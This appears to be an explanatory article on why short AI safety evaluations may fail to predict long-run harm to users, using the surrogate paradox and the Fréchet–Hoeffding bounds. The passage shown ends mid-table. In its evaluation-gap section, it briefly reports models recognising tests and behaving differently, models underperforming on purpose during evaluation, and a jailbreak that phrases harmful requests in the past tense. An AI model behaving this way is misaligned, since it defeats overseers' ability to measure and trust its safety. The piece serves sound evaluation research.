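# Predicting long-run harm from short AI safety evaluations: the surrogate paradox and the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds

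## What is inferred when a short test is used to judge long-run harm

A safety evaluation tests how an AI model behaves, usually before its public release. Testers send the model requests, grade its replies and combine the grades into a score. A single case takes minutes and a trial with human volunteers usually takes weeks, but some of the harms that worry developers and governments take longer to appear. Someone may grow dependent on a chatbot over months of daily conversation, lose a skill through disuse, or follow financial advice whose cost shows up the next year. A company that releases a model because it did well in testing is using an early measurement in place of a later outcome. Statisticians call such a measurement a surrogate, or proxy.

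Medicine has long relied on quick surrogates such as blood tests because trials that wait for deaths are slow. But biomarkers that correlate with survival across patients need not predict a treatment's effect on survival, as Schultzberg (2026) points out in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* Two results from statistics apply to the same problem in AI. In the surrogate paradox, a change improves a surrogate that correlates with better outcomes, yet makes the outcome worse. The Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds are the limits on how often two events can occur together when researchers know only how often each one occurs.

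### The inference

Suppose a company wants to replace model A with model B. The reasoning runs like this:

1. B scores better than A on a short safety test.
2. In the past, better scores have gone with less harm.
3. So B will do less harm than A over a year of use.

Companies regularly publish evidence of how their models' scores compare. In a safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model responds more safely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests, some drawn from real use and some written by people trying to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (a system card is a company's published account of how it tested a model) covers an actual swap of A for B. In October 2025, the company updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, and it reported 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of its standards. That is a large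 improvement in the replies, but it doesn't measure how the people who received them fared over the following months.

Sometimes even the scores do not all support the same conclusion. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described its results for Claude Mythos 5.1 as mixed. The model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, but it did about as well as its predecessor in longer conversations.

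The claim that better scores have gone with less harm is harder to support, partly because it can mean several different things. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, distinguishes four claims that people make for an evaluation:

- An automated judge grades individual outputs as humans would.
- A benchmark, meaning a standardised test, ranks models as people do.
- Within a trial, a change affects each user's outcome only by way of the surrogate.
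- Across many past changes to a product, the effect on the evaluation predicts the effect on users.

Standard validation work mostly checks whether a short test agrees with human graders and human rankings. But a decision to release a model relies on the claim that past changes which improved the test score also reduced long-run harm. A company can have excellent evidence of agreement with human graders without having any evidence for that claim.

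### What a short evaluation measures

A short safety test often measures a single reply. Anthropic describes a test in which Claude receives one message related to suicide or self-harm, with no earlier conversation or other context, and graders assess the response. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 68% rely on isolated, single-turn interactions. The main or only result in 79% of the benchmarks is a proportion of passes and failures, which leaves out how serious a failure was. They also found that 81% cover only risks that the designers had specified beforehand.

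A longer test may cover a whole session, which *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) defines as an uninterrupted period of conversation between a user and a chatbot. The paper focuses on risks that build up across sessions. A user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation may be exploring a topic, but ten mentions spread over ten weekly conversations may be a sign of something worse. A test confined to one session cannot distinguish between these cases.

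Researchers also run controlled experiments in which volunteers use a chatbot and answer questionnaires. These come closest to the outcome of interest because they measure people, but they typically last weeks. The trials that Mitchell and colleagues cite ran for three, four and twelve weeks. Longer trials lose participants. Simulations in which a language model plays the user avoid losing participants, but most current simulators cover only a few sessions and drift into unrealistic scenarios when researchers extend them.

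### Why releases do not wait

Online platforms faced this problem before AI developers did. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. It reports that a typical product experiment lasts between three days and three months. The participants agreed that platforms care most about outcomes over a quarter or a year, but that experiments long enough to observe those outcomes directly would be infeasible. Platforms therefore run short experiments and extrapolate. At least seven also run some single-feature experiments for three months or more, so longer trials are possible when a company thinks the answer is worth the delay.

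AI developers have even less time. GPT-5.6 became available to the public on July 9, 2026, according to *AISN #77*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated September 3, eight weeks later. A study that followed GPT-5.6's users for a year from launch day would end in July 2027, long after OpenAI had moved on to a newer model. Applying its findings to the current model would require much the same kind of inference again.

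Competition adds to the pressure. A developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious rival, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, with advisers from over 30 countries. Governments face a related difficulty, which the report calls the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may lead to ineffective or even harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

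Short experiments have nevertheless served the platforms rather well. Most participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe thought it rare for an effect to be good in the short run and bad in the long run, or the reverse. They named exceptions, including changes to signals of content quality, aggressive charging in games, and some pricing experiments. This is only partly reassuring for AI safety. A platform comparing early and late effects often measures the same metric twice, such as daily active users after two weeks and again after two months, whereas a safety evaluation grades replies to predict what will happen to a person. The workshop's exceptions also resemble the cases that matter here, since several involve a product that people used more at first and less once its poor quality had affected them.

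### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. They also note that companies and governments partly base important release decisions on these tests.

Several faults contribute to the gap between test results and long-run harm. Some benchmarks do not measure what their designers claim, for instance because a model can find the right multiple-choice answer by a shortcut. Models have become more likely to recognise a test and behave differently during it, and in experiments some have underperformed during evaluation. Testers also cannot foresee every way a system will fail. For example, researchers got past one kind of safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense.

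The *International AI Safety Report* describes an experiment in which researchers gave language models extra training to make them sound warm or empathetic. Those models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the original models, so the scores would have given little sign that the originals were more reliable. OpenAI acknowledges a related limit of its own alignment tests in the change log of the GPT-6 Astra card, warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

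Better test design could fix much of this. The warm models' errors were in their replies, so a broader test could have caught them at the time. Better design would help less with harm that accumulates over months. Bengio and colleagues found little research on sustained chatbot use that follows the same people over time, though early studies of that kind have begun to appear.

### An example with the numbers left open

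Suppose model A has been in use for a year, and 8% of its users suffered some lasting harm in that time. The company also has a model B, which nobody has used for a year. It randomly assigns users to A or B for a two-week test, so the results for the two models are comparable. Reviewers flag a user if they find an unsafe reply in that person's conversations. They flag 10% of A's users and 5% of B's.

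Out of every 1,000 users of A, reviewers flagged 100 and a later survey counted 80 who had come to harm, but no record shows how many people were in both groups. In practice, such a record is often impossible to collect. As Schultzberg notes, an offline evaluation scores a model's outputs while the later metric measures users' behaviour, so nobody could observe both on the same unit.

B halves the flags, but concluding that it will also halve the harm, from 8% to 4%, assumes that harm changes in proportion to flags. Yu and colleagues caution that halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm, because nobody has established how the scale relates to what happens to people. Even the weaker claim that harm will fall by some amount requires an assumption about why flags and harm are associated.

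Two letters keep the directions straight. S is the score, and a higher S means that the test judged the model safer. H is long-run harm, and a higher H is worse. Since a flag is a bad result, a user without a flag has S = 1 and a user with one has S = 0; a user who comes to harm has H = 1, and everyone else has H = 0. The average score is then 0.90 under A and 0.95 under B. What the company hopes for is that S goes up and H goes down. (In work on product metrics a higher outcome is usually the better one, so a sign has to flip when its results are carried over to harm.)

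A few terms from statistics are needed as well.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | The change whose effect is in question | Swapping A for B |
| Potential outcomes | What would happen to the same person under each option | A user's harm under A and under B, written H_A and H_B |
| Average effect | The mean difference between potential outcomes across a population | +0.05 on the score; unknown on harm |
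| Marginal distribution | How one quantity is spread over a population, taken alone | Under A, 10% flagged; under A, 8% harmed |
| Joint distribution | How two quantities occur together in the same people | The share of A's users both flagged and harmed; unknown |
| Confounding | A common cause makes two things go together | A personal crisis leads to both flags and later harm |
| Identification | The data and stated assumptions fix a single value | Achieved for the effect on the score, not for the effect on harm |

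The average effect on harm is E[H_B] − E[H_A], where E is the average over all users. The company knows that E[H_A] is 0.08 but does not know E[H_B]. It uses the short test to try to estimate E[H_B], or at least to show that it is below 0.08.

Because of confounding, even a strong link between flags and harm may not mean that reducing flags would reduce harm. Sigerson and colleagues give an example from the platforms: people with a lot of free time are more active both this week and next year, so early and later activity are correlated whether or not one causes the other. With a chatbot, the common cause might be a crisis in the user's life, which makes their conversations more likely to draw an unsafe reply and also makes them more likely to be worse off in a year. If that accounts for the whole link, a model with better replies will get fewer flags without reducing the harm.

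Collecting more of the same data can't fix a failure of identification. If the company tested a million users of B for two weeks, it would know the 5% very precisely but still have no figure for long-run harm under B. Without observing that harm, the company has to rely on an assumption to estimate it.

### Three questions about harm

The simplest question is whether average harm rises when B replaces A. The answer depends only on the average harm under A and under B, not on which individuals are harmed.

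Averages can fail to show who is harmed. If B harmed 8% of its users, as A does, the average effect would be zero. But B could still spare everyone A would have harmed and harm a different 8% who would have been fine with A. No experiment shows this directly, because nobody lives through the same year once with A and once with B.

Some evidence suggests that scores already conceal differences between people. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, collected health and financial advice from three leading models of the time and had another language model rate its safety on a seven-point scale. Without information about the user, the advice rated about 5, "safe". When the judge was also given the profile of a highly vulnerable user, such as someone with debts, a chronic illness and nobody to turn to, the same advice rated about 3, "somewhat unsafe". For users with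 few vulnerabilities, it rated 5 to 6. Ratings were lower for highly vulnerable users across all three models and both domains. The exact figures deserve little weight, because the researchers did not check the judge's ratings against human experts on a large scale, and the ratings are still forecasts of harm.

A company or regulator comparing several models may care less about the size of any effect than about which model ranks worst for long-run harm. Even if models with higher test scores do less harm on average, the worst model may be an exception to that trend.

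## How a better score can come with more harm: the surrogate paradox

### The heart-rhythm drugs

People who survive a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and those who do have a higher risk of sudden death. By the mid-1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, and it seemed reasonable to expect that the drugs would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested whether suppressing the beats with encainide, flecainide or moricizine would reduce deaths over the long term (summarized in American College of Cardiology, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 2010). The patients had suffered a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour, but few or no symptoms from them.

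In the first stage, the investigators gave patients the drugs to see whether the extra beats went away. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients entered this stage and the drugs suppressed the arrhythmia in 1,727 of them, or 75%. In the second stage, the investigators randomly assigned those 1,727 to an active drug or a placebo, so everyone who took a drug in this stage had already improved on the surrogate.

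After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The drugs multiplied the risk of death by about 2.5, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 4.5. The difference was proportionally larger for non-fatal cardiac arrests and deaths from arrhythmia, the events doctors had hoped to prevent, with 33 on the drugs and 9 on placebo. The investigators stopped giving patients the two drugs. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

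Investigators tested the third drug, moricizine, in a second trial. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992), an article on the redesign, explains that they now sought patients who were more likely to have serious arrhythmias. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, a case report and literature review, says that this trial also ended early, in 1992, because more patients on the drug were dying.

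A table from the US National Academies lists CAST as the first study to test a surrogate in which treatment improved the biomarker but patients did worse. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent review, argues that doctors then applied the result too widely, to heart conditions the trial had not covered. But the trial's first stage closely resembles a rule that only models with good safety scores may be sold. In CAST, every patient on a drug had passed the equivalent test, and more than twice as many of them died as patients on placebo.

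### What counts as the paradox

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, gave the phenomenon its name. Their definition, restated for a score and a harm, has three parts:

- Replacing A with B raises the average score: E[S_B] > E[S_A].
- Raising the score, by itself, lowers average harm.
- Replacing A with B raises average harm: E[H_B] > E[H_A].

The second part concerns cause and effect, but many later writers use a looser version in which the surrogate is only correlated with better outcomes. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) defines the paradox that way and gives the heart-rhythm drugs as an example. CAST clearly fits the looser version, since extra beats are correlated with sudden death. It is less certain that CAST fits the original version, because the trial did not show that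 suppressing the extra beats harmlessly would have helped anybody. The looser version matters more for AI evaluations, where the evidence for a score is usually a correlation.

### Prentice's criteria

Statisticians had tried to say what makes a good surrogate well before Chen and colleagues wrote. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed that a surrogate should provide a valid test of whether a treatment has any effect on the true outcome. Prentice turned this into two criteria that researchers can check when they have both measurements:

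- At any given value of the surrogate, the rate of the true outcome is the same under every treatment.
- The rate of the true outcome differs between values of the surrogate.

The first is the surrogacy assumption. For a chatbot, it means that once the company knows a user's score, learning whether they used A or B would not improve its forecast of harm.

This condition is hard to meet, as Prentice showed with breast-cancer screening. Researchers wanted to count advanced cancers instead of waiting for deaths. The definition of "advanced" had to be broad enough that women without the diagnosis had almost no risk of dying from breast cancer, but strict enough that women with it faced the same risk whether or not they had been screened. Broadening the definition helps meet the first requirement but makes the second harder to meet. Reviewers who flag unsafe conversations face the same difficulty.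 If they flag only the most dangerous replies, much of the harm will fall on unflagged users, perhaps more of it under one model than the other. If they flag every small fault, the flagged users will include both mild and serious cases, in proportions that may differ between models.

Prentice also stressed that a surrogate is valid only for particular comparisons. Blood pressure might work for comparing two blood-pressure drugs but be useless for comparing two drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, a safety score that worked for two versions of a model trained the same way might fail for a new model that remembers past conversations.

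Even a score that meets both criteria can mislead anyone who looks only at its average. Suppose a test gives each user's conversations a score of 0, 1 or 2.

| Score | Harm at that score, under either model | Share of A's users | Share of B's users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| 1 | 2% | 80% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 10% | 70% |
| **Average score** | | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| **Users harmed** | | 3.7% | 4.9% |

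Higher scores go with less harm, and the harm at each score is the same for both models. B has the better average score because most of its users moved from 1 to 2. But that move spares very few people, while B also doubles the share of users at 0, where most of the harm occurs. Prentice saw that changes in a surrogate can offset each other and leave average risk unchanged, and asked researchers to justify ruling this out. Here the added harm at 0 outweighs the harm prevented by the move from 1 to 2, so B causes more harm overall.

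This can't happen with a simple flag. A flag has only two possible scores, so a higher average always means fewer people get the bad one.

### Principal and strong surrogates

Prentice's first criterion compares groups of people after treatment has already affected their surrogate. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues note that randomizing treatment does not remove confounding between the surrogate and the outcome, because nobody assigned the surrogate at random. Later definitions therefore start from what would happen to the same person under each treatment.

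Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*, review two of them. Frangakis and Rubin's principal surrogate satisfies causal necessity, which means that if the treatment would not change a person's surrogate, it does not change that person's outcome either. Lauritzen's strong surrogate meets a stricter requirement, that the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate, so every strong surrogate is also a principal surrogate.

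A model with better scores can do more harm even if higher scores reduce harm and the score is a strong surrogate, meaning that B can affect harm only through it. Chen and colleagues showed this with an invented example, which Yin and colleagues reproduce, about a heart-rhythm drug. The drug works only by suppressing the arrhythmia, but there are two kinds of patient, and doctors cannot tell them apart.

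| | 30% of patients | 70% of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of suppression without the drug | 98% | 2% |
| Chance of suppression with the drug | 79% | 99% |
| Chance of a good outcome without suppression | 0% | 98% |
| Chance of a good outcome with suppression | 98% | 99% |

The drug lowers the chance of a good outcome by 4.9 percentage points, even though, averaged over everybody, it raises the chance of suppression by 62.2 points and suppression raises the chance of a good outcome by 30.1 points. Multiplying those two effects gives a predicted gain of nearly 19 points.

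The loss comes from the smaller group. These patients' outcomes depend almost entirely on suppression, and the drug makes suppression 19 percentage points less likely. In the larger group, the drug makes suppression 97 points more likely, but these patients would have done well anyway. Strong and principal surrogates are both defined by the path along which a treatment works. Neither definition requires the treatment to improve the surrogate in the patients whose outcomes depend on it.

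Yin and colleagues point out that multiplying the two average effects would have been correct if nothing had influenced both the surrogate and the outcome. In this example, the type of patient influences both.

Chen and colleagues proposed the term "consistent surrogate" for a surrogate that avoids the paradox, meaning that the direction of a treatment's effect on the surrogate correctly indicates the direction of its effect on the outcome. A release decision needs this property, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the size of the effect on the outcome. In *Evaluating Surrogates in Individual Treatment Regimes*, Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025) construct an example in which a treatment improves both measures for everyone, but improves the surrogate most for the people whose outcomes it improves least. Someone who could afford to treat only half the population, and chose them by the effect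 on the surrogate, would treat the half whose outcomes improve least.

### A harmful effect outside the score

In 2013, VanderWeele set out three ways a surrogate can fail to be consistent, which Shafie Khorassani and colleagues summarise: the treatment may affect the outcome directly, the surrogate and outcome may share a cause, or the treatment may affect the surrogate in some people and the outcome in others. The calculations below use invented numbers on an arbitrary scale of harm.

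The first case is a direct effect of B on harm. B raises every user's score by 1, and each point on the score cuts harm by 0.5. B also adds 0.8 to harm in a way the test does not measure. Harm therefore rises by 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

A chatbot could score better and cause more harm by being better company. Suppose developers train B to respond more carefully and warmly than A to people in distress. Graders approve of B's replies, and the replies do help. But some users now spend their evenings with B instead of with friends, and after a year they are lonelier than they would have been with A, even though no single reply was unsafe. To learn whether real chatbots have such effects, we need to look at the studies that followed users over time.

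Prentice had warned about this possibility in cancer trials, where tumour shrinkage is a poor stand-in for survival if the treatment is toxic enough to kill. The same thing may have happened in CAST. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that safety data from 1980 and 1985 had already linked flecainide to new arrhythmias, especially in patients with heart disease. New arrhythmias would be a direct harm alongside the suppression of extra beats, though the trial did not establish how the drugs caused the deaths.

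### A common cause of good scores and low harm

In the next example, the score reflects how cautious the user is. Let U = 1 for cautious users and U = 0 for careless ones, and suppose there are equal numbers of each. Harm is H = 0.1S − 1.3U, where S is the score and a negative value means less harm than a careless user with a score of 0 would suffer. Under A, careless users score 0 and cautious users score 1. B raises everyone's score by 1.

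| | Score under A | Harm under A | Score under B | Harm under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless users | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Cautious users | 1 | −1.2 | 2 | −1.1 |

Among A's users, a score one point higher goes with 1.2 less harm, and the same pattern appears among B's users. But this difference comes from caution, which B does not change. Raising the score without changing caution adds 0.1 to everyone's harm.

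Cautious chatbot users might ask clear questions, which draw fewer faulty replies, and check the answers before acting on them. Their conversations would then get good scores, and they would come to little harm. If the company raises scores by having the model add warnings and refuse more often, harm could still increase, because careless users are no more careful than before and a few people who would have got useful help give up and ask a worse source.

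This isn't quite the paradox under the original definition, because raising the score does not reduce harm. It does fit the looser definition, and a company that had only correlations could not tell which definition applied.

A strong correlation between surrogate and outcome does not rule out the paradox. Xu and colleagues give an example in which a treatment raises the surrogate by one unit and worsens the outcome by one unit, while a background trait raises both. As the trait's influence grows, the correlation approaches 1, but the treatment still worsens the outcome by one unit. When the trait has ten times the effect of the treatment, their formula gives a correlation of 0.94.

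### Gains and losses in different people

VanderWeele's remaining route, a lack of transitivity, needs neither a direct effect nor a score that is harmful in itself. For 70% of users, B raises the score by 1, and each point cuts their harm by 0.1. For the other 30%, B lowers the score by 1, and each point is worth a full unit of harm. The averages are encouraging:

- The average score changes by 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = +0.4.
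- A point on the score cuts harm by 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.37 on average.

Multiplying them predicts that harm will fall by about 0.15. In fact, harm falls by 0.1 for 70% of users and rises by 1 for the other 30%, so on average it rises by 0.23 (−0.07 + 0.30).

If B raises a person's S, and a higher S lowers that person's H, then B lowers their H, provided H depends on nothing else. This can fail for averages, because the people whose scores B raises may not be the people for whom a higher score reduces harm. The invented heart-drug example has the same structure.

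This may be the most realistic route for a general-purpose chatbot, because its users differ so much. B might answer everyday questions about money and health better than A for people who would have coped with a mediocre answer, but give worse answers to a minority who are in crisis and act on what they read. Kempermann and colleagues found that the same advice rates much lower for highly vulnerable users, which suggests that groups like these exist. A company could look for the problem by reporting scores separately for each group, if it knows who is in which. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) defines a version of the paradox for individuals, in which more people get a worse outcome from a treatment than get a worse surrogate value from it.

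### Conditions that exclude the paradox

VanderWeele's Proposition 3 gives conditions under which a better score cannot come with more harm on average. Adapted to harm, and for users whom a company has assigned to A or B at random, they are:

1. Under each model, users with higher scores suffer no more harm on average than users with lower scores.
2. B shifts the whole distribution of scores upwards. For every possible score s, at least as large a share of users score above s with B as with A.
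3. At every score, B's users suffer no more harm on average than A's users with the same score.

If all three hold, average harm under B is no higher than under A. The proof takes two steps. Average harm under B is the harm at each score, weighted by the share of B's users who have that score:

E[H_B] = Σ E[H | B, s] · P(s | B)

Condition 3 means that replacing B's harm at each score with A's cannot make the sum smaller. Conditions 1 and 2 mean that then replacing B's distribution of scores with A's cannot make it smaller either, because this moves people towards lower scores, where harm is at least as high. The sum is now E[H_A], so E[H_B] ≤ E[H_A].

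In every example above harm did rise, so each must break at least one condition.

| Example | 1. Higher scores go with no more harm | 2. Whole distribution shifts up | 3. No more harm at equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of 0, 1 and 2 | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| Direct effect | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Common cause | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Gains and losses, everyone starting from one score | Holds | Fails | No equal scores to compare |
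| Invented heart-drug example | Holds | Holds | Fails |

The last two rows have the same structure but break different conditions. If everyone has the same score under A, B pushes 30% of users below it, so the distribution as a whole has not shifted up, which breaks condition 2. (Condition 1 holds in that row as long as the two groups suffer similar harm under A.) In the heart-drug example, the arrhythmia is either suppressed or not, so a higher average is enough to satisfy condition 2. A different condition fails, among patients whose arrhythmia persists. About 97% of them have a good outcome without the drug, since nearly all belong to the group that does well anyway, but only about 10% do with the drug, because most of them now belong to the other group.

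The common cause breaks condition 3 for a similar reason. Among users with a score of 1, A's are all cautious and B's are all careless. A company that saw more harm among B's users than among A's users with the same score could not tell from this alone whether B had a harmful side effect or had only changed which users get which score.

Condition 1 holds in every row of the table. It is the closest of the three conditions to the usual evidence for a safety score, which is that better scores have gone with less harm in the past. It rules out the paradox only when the other two conditions also hold.

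Harm can still fall when a condition fails. In the direct-effect example, suppose B adds only 0.3 to harm outside the score. B's users still do worse than A's at equal scores, so condition 3 fails. But the better score cuts harm by 0.5, so harm falls by 0.2 overall. Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, point out that such conditions are sufficient but not necessary to rule out the paradox, which makes a violation hard to interpret. After a violation, the paradox is no longer ruled out, but we have no estimate of how likely it is.

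### Harms that have no common unit

Averaging harms requires scoring them on a single scale, which is awkward when they range from a wasted afternoon to a suicide attempt. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues, 2026) restates three conditions, C1 to C3, for comparisons that use only the order of outcomes from worse to better. Parast, Cai and Tian introduced these conditions in 2024.

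C2 is the same upward shift in scores as before. C1 and C3 are stricter than VanderWeele's versions because they apply to every level of harm, while his apply only to the average. Under C1, users with higher scores are less likely to suffer harm above any given severity. Under C3, B's users are less likely to suffer such harm than A's users with the same score. A model that made minor harms rarer and catastrophic ones more common could satisfy the condition on average harm and still violate C3.

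The conclusion also takes a different form, comparing a randomly chosen user of B with a randomly chosen user of A. If B's user is more likely than not to have the better score, counting ties as half, then B's user is also more likely than not to have the better outcome. This comparison only requires ranking outcomes, so nobody has to decide how many wasted afternoons are as bad as one suicide attempt.

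### Where anyone can check the conditions

Conditions 1, 3, C1 and C3 all involve harm under B. A company deciding whether to release B has no data on that harm, and if it did, it could compare harm directly and wouldn't need the score. Hsiao and colleagues describe the usual workaround, in which researchers check the conditions in an earlier study that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, then apply the surrogate in a new study that measured only the surrogate.

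For AI, the earlier study would cover a past change of model, such as from an older model to A, after which the company followed users of both for a year. Suppose the study found that all three conditions held. To apply that finding to the change from A to B, the company would need the comparability assumption, which is that the link between score and harm is the same in the new setting as in the old data. Hsiao and colleagues think this assumption is unlikely to hold exactly in practice, and propose resilience measures of how far the link would have to change before harm rose.

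There are good reasons to doubt it for chatbots in particular. Developers may train B to do well on the test itself, and people may use a more capable model for riskier things. B may also score higher than any earlier model, in which case the old data contain no comparable scores.

Yin and colleagues found a criterion that does not require outcomes under the new treatment. They assume that the surrogate is strong and that it and the outcome each have two possible values. Their motivating case was a trial of 4,733 people with diabetes that compared an intensive blood-pressure target with the standard one. An older British study had followed patients on standard treatment for about ten years, so the researchers had data on long-run deaths under the standard treatment but only on blood pressure under the intensive one. The same kind of data is missing when a model is released.

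For such data, Yin and colleagues derived the lowest and highest effects on the outcome that the evidence allows. It is not enough for the surrogate to have a beneficial effect on the outcome. The paradox is impossible if that effect is larger than a threshold, which researchers can calculate from the data. Applied to flags and harm, the threshold is the smaller of two sums:

- the share of B's users with a flag, plus the share of A's users with neither a flag nor harm;
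- twice the share of A's users with neither, plus the share of A's users with both.

The criterion is also the best possible for this kind of data, because whenever the effect falls short of the threshold, some process that includes the paradox could have produced exactly the same figures.

Rare harms make the threshold very hard to reach. In the example with 1,000 users of A, reviewers flagged 100 and 80 came to harm. Suppose 40 people were in both groups, which leaves 860 in neither. With B's flag rate at 5%, the first sum is 0.05 + 0.86 = 0.91 and the second is 1.76. To exclude the paradox, giving everyone an unflagged conversation instead of a flagged one would have to cut the share of people harmed by more than 91 percentage points. This is impossible because 60 of A's users were flagged but not harmed and 40 were harmed without a flag, so the effect could be at most 90 points.

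Even in the most favourable case, where all 80 people who came to harm had a flag, the effect would have to exceed 95 points. A flagged conversation would have to harm almost everyone who had one, yet 20 of the 100 flagged users came to no harm. The criterion can be more useful when bad outcomes are common and closely tied to the surrogate.

The company in the example could not calculate its threshold, because Yin and colleagues' criterion requires two quantities the company does not know: the size of the score's own effect on harm, and the number of A's users who had both a flag and later harm.

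## What can be known when scores and harms are measured separately: the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds

In the running example, the company does not know how many of A's users were both flagged and harmed, but the two totals limit that number. Reviewers flagged 100 of every 1,000 users, and 80 of every 1,000 were harmed, so at most 80 can be in both groups. The Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds express this reasoning as a formula.

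### How far two groups can overlap

Suppose a share u of a population belongs to one group and a share v belongs to another. Let p be the share in both. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | In the second group | Not in the second group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In the first group** | p | u − p | u |
| **Not in the first group** | v − p | 1 − u − v + p | 1 − u |
| **Total** | v | 1 − v | 1 |

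No cell can be negative. So p cannot exceed u or v, and it cannot be less than 0 or less than u + v − 1:

max(0, u + v − 1) ≤ p ≤ min(u, v)

Every p in this range gives a valid table, so the totals alone cannot narrow the range. Statisticians call such bounds sharp. The lower limit is above zero only when the two groups' shares add up to more than 100%. If 70% of users like a chatbot and 60% use it daily, at least 30% must do both.

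Flags and harm are much rarer. With u = 0.10 and v = 0.08, anywhere from 0 to 8% of A's users could have both had a flag and come to harm. If nobody was in both groups, the harm rate was zero among the 100 flagged users and 8.9% among the 900 who passed (80 out of 900). If all 80 people who came to harm had a flag, the rate was 80% among flagged users and zero among those who passed.

Social scientists call this problem ecological inference, and they have used these limits since Duncan and Davis published them in 1953. *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification* (2018) discusses an election example in which researchers want to know what share of black voters chose Trump but have only each precinct's racial make-up and vote totals. *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice* (2021) gives a medical case that closely matches the chatbot example. Public data may record how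 common obesity and cirrhosis each are, but not how common cirrhosis is among people with obesity.

Similar limits apply when harm has degrees. Suppose the company rates harm from 0 to 100 and knows only that the average is 8. *Partial Identification of Individual-Level Parameters Using Aggregate Data in a Nonparametric Model* (2024) points out that an average like this could come from a population in which everyone is at one end of the scale or the other. Here, 8% of users would be at 100 and the rest at 0. Average harm among flagged users could therefore be anything from 0 to 80.

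### Sklar's theorem

In 1959, Abe Sklar proved that a joint distribution can always be split into two parts: how each quantity is spread, and how the quantities go together. Let F(s) be the share of users with a score of s or lower, and G(h) the share with harm of h or lower. Zhang and Richardson (2024), in *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables*, state the theorem for two quantities. There is a function C, called a copula, such that

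P(S ≤ s and H ≤ h) = C(F(s), G(h))

F and G are the marginal distributions, which the company can learn by measuring scores and harms separately. The copula holds everything else. Whatever it is, it must satisfy

max(0, u + v − 1) ≤ C(u, v) ≤ min(u, v)

This is the inequality from the table, where one group is the users who score s or lower and the other is the users whose harm is h or lower. (Versions exist for more than two quantities, such as several tests or many sessions.)

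The two limits correspond to the most extreme ways scores and harms could be related. Under perfect positive dependence, C(u, v) = min(u, v), and users rank in the same order on both measures. Since a high S is good and a high H is bad, this is the worst case for a safety test, because the users with the best scores come to the most harm. In the running example, all 80 people who came to harm would have passed the test. Under perfect negative dependence, C(u, v) = max(0, u + v − 1), and the rankings run in opposite directions, so the users with the worst scores come to the most harm. In that case, all 80 would have had a flag.

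When scores and harms both vary continuously, only one copula fits a given joint distribution, but many can fit when both are yes/no measures. *A Sklar-Type Decomposition for Positive Binary Distributions and a Gibbs Interpretation* (2026) explains that the cumulative share for a yes/no variable jumps from 0 to some value p and then to 1, so the data don't determine the copula between those values. Geenens (2019), in *An essay on copula modelling for discrete random vectors*, argues that this causes serious inconsistencies when researchers fit copula models to such data.

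The bounds avoid this difficulty because the example needs the copula at only one point, C(0.10, 0.92), which is the share of A's users who had a flag but came to no harm. That share lies between 2% and 10%, so the share who had a flag and came to harm is again between 0% and 8%.

### What the bounds imply about model B

To get from B's lower flag rate to harm, the company can make the surrogacy assumption, so that A's harm rates among flagged users and among users who passed carry over to B. If the people followed for a year differ from those in the new test, this also requires the comparability assumption. Write r_F for the harm rate among flagged users and r_P for the rate among those who passed. Then

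E[H_B] − E[H_A] = (0.05 − 0.10) × (r_F − r_P)

Everything now depends on how many of A's users were in both groups.

| Users of A both flagged and harmed, per 1,000 | Harm rate among flagged users | Harm rate among users who passed | Harm under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 8.9% | 8.4% |
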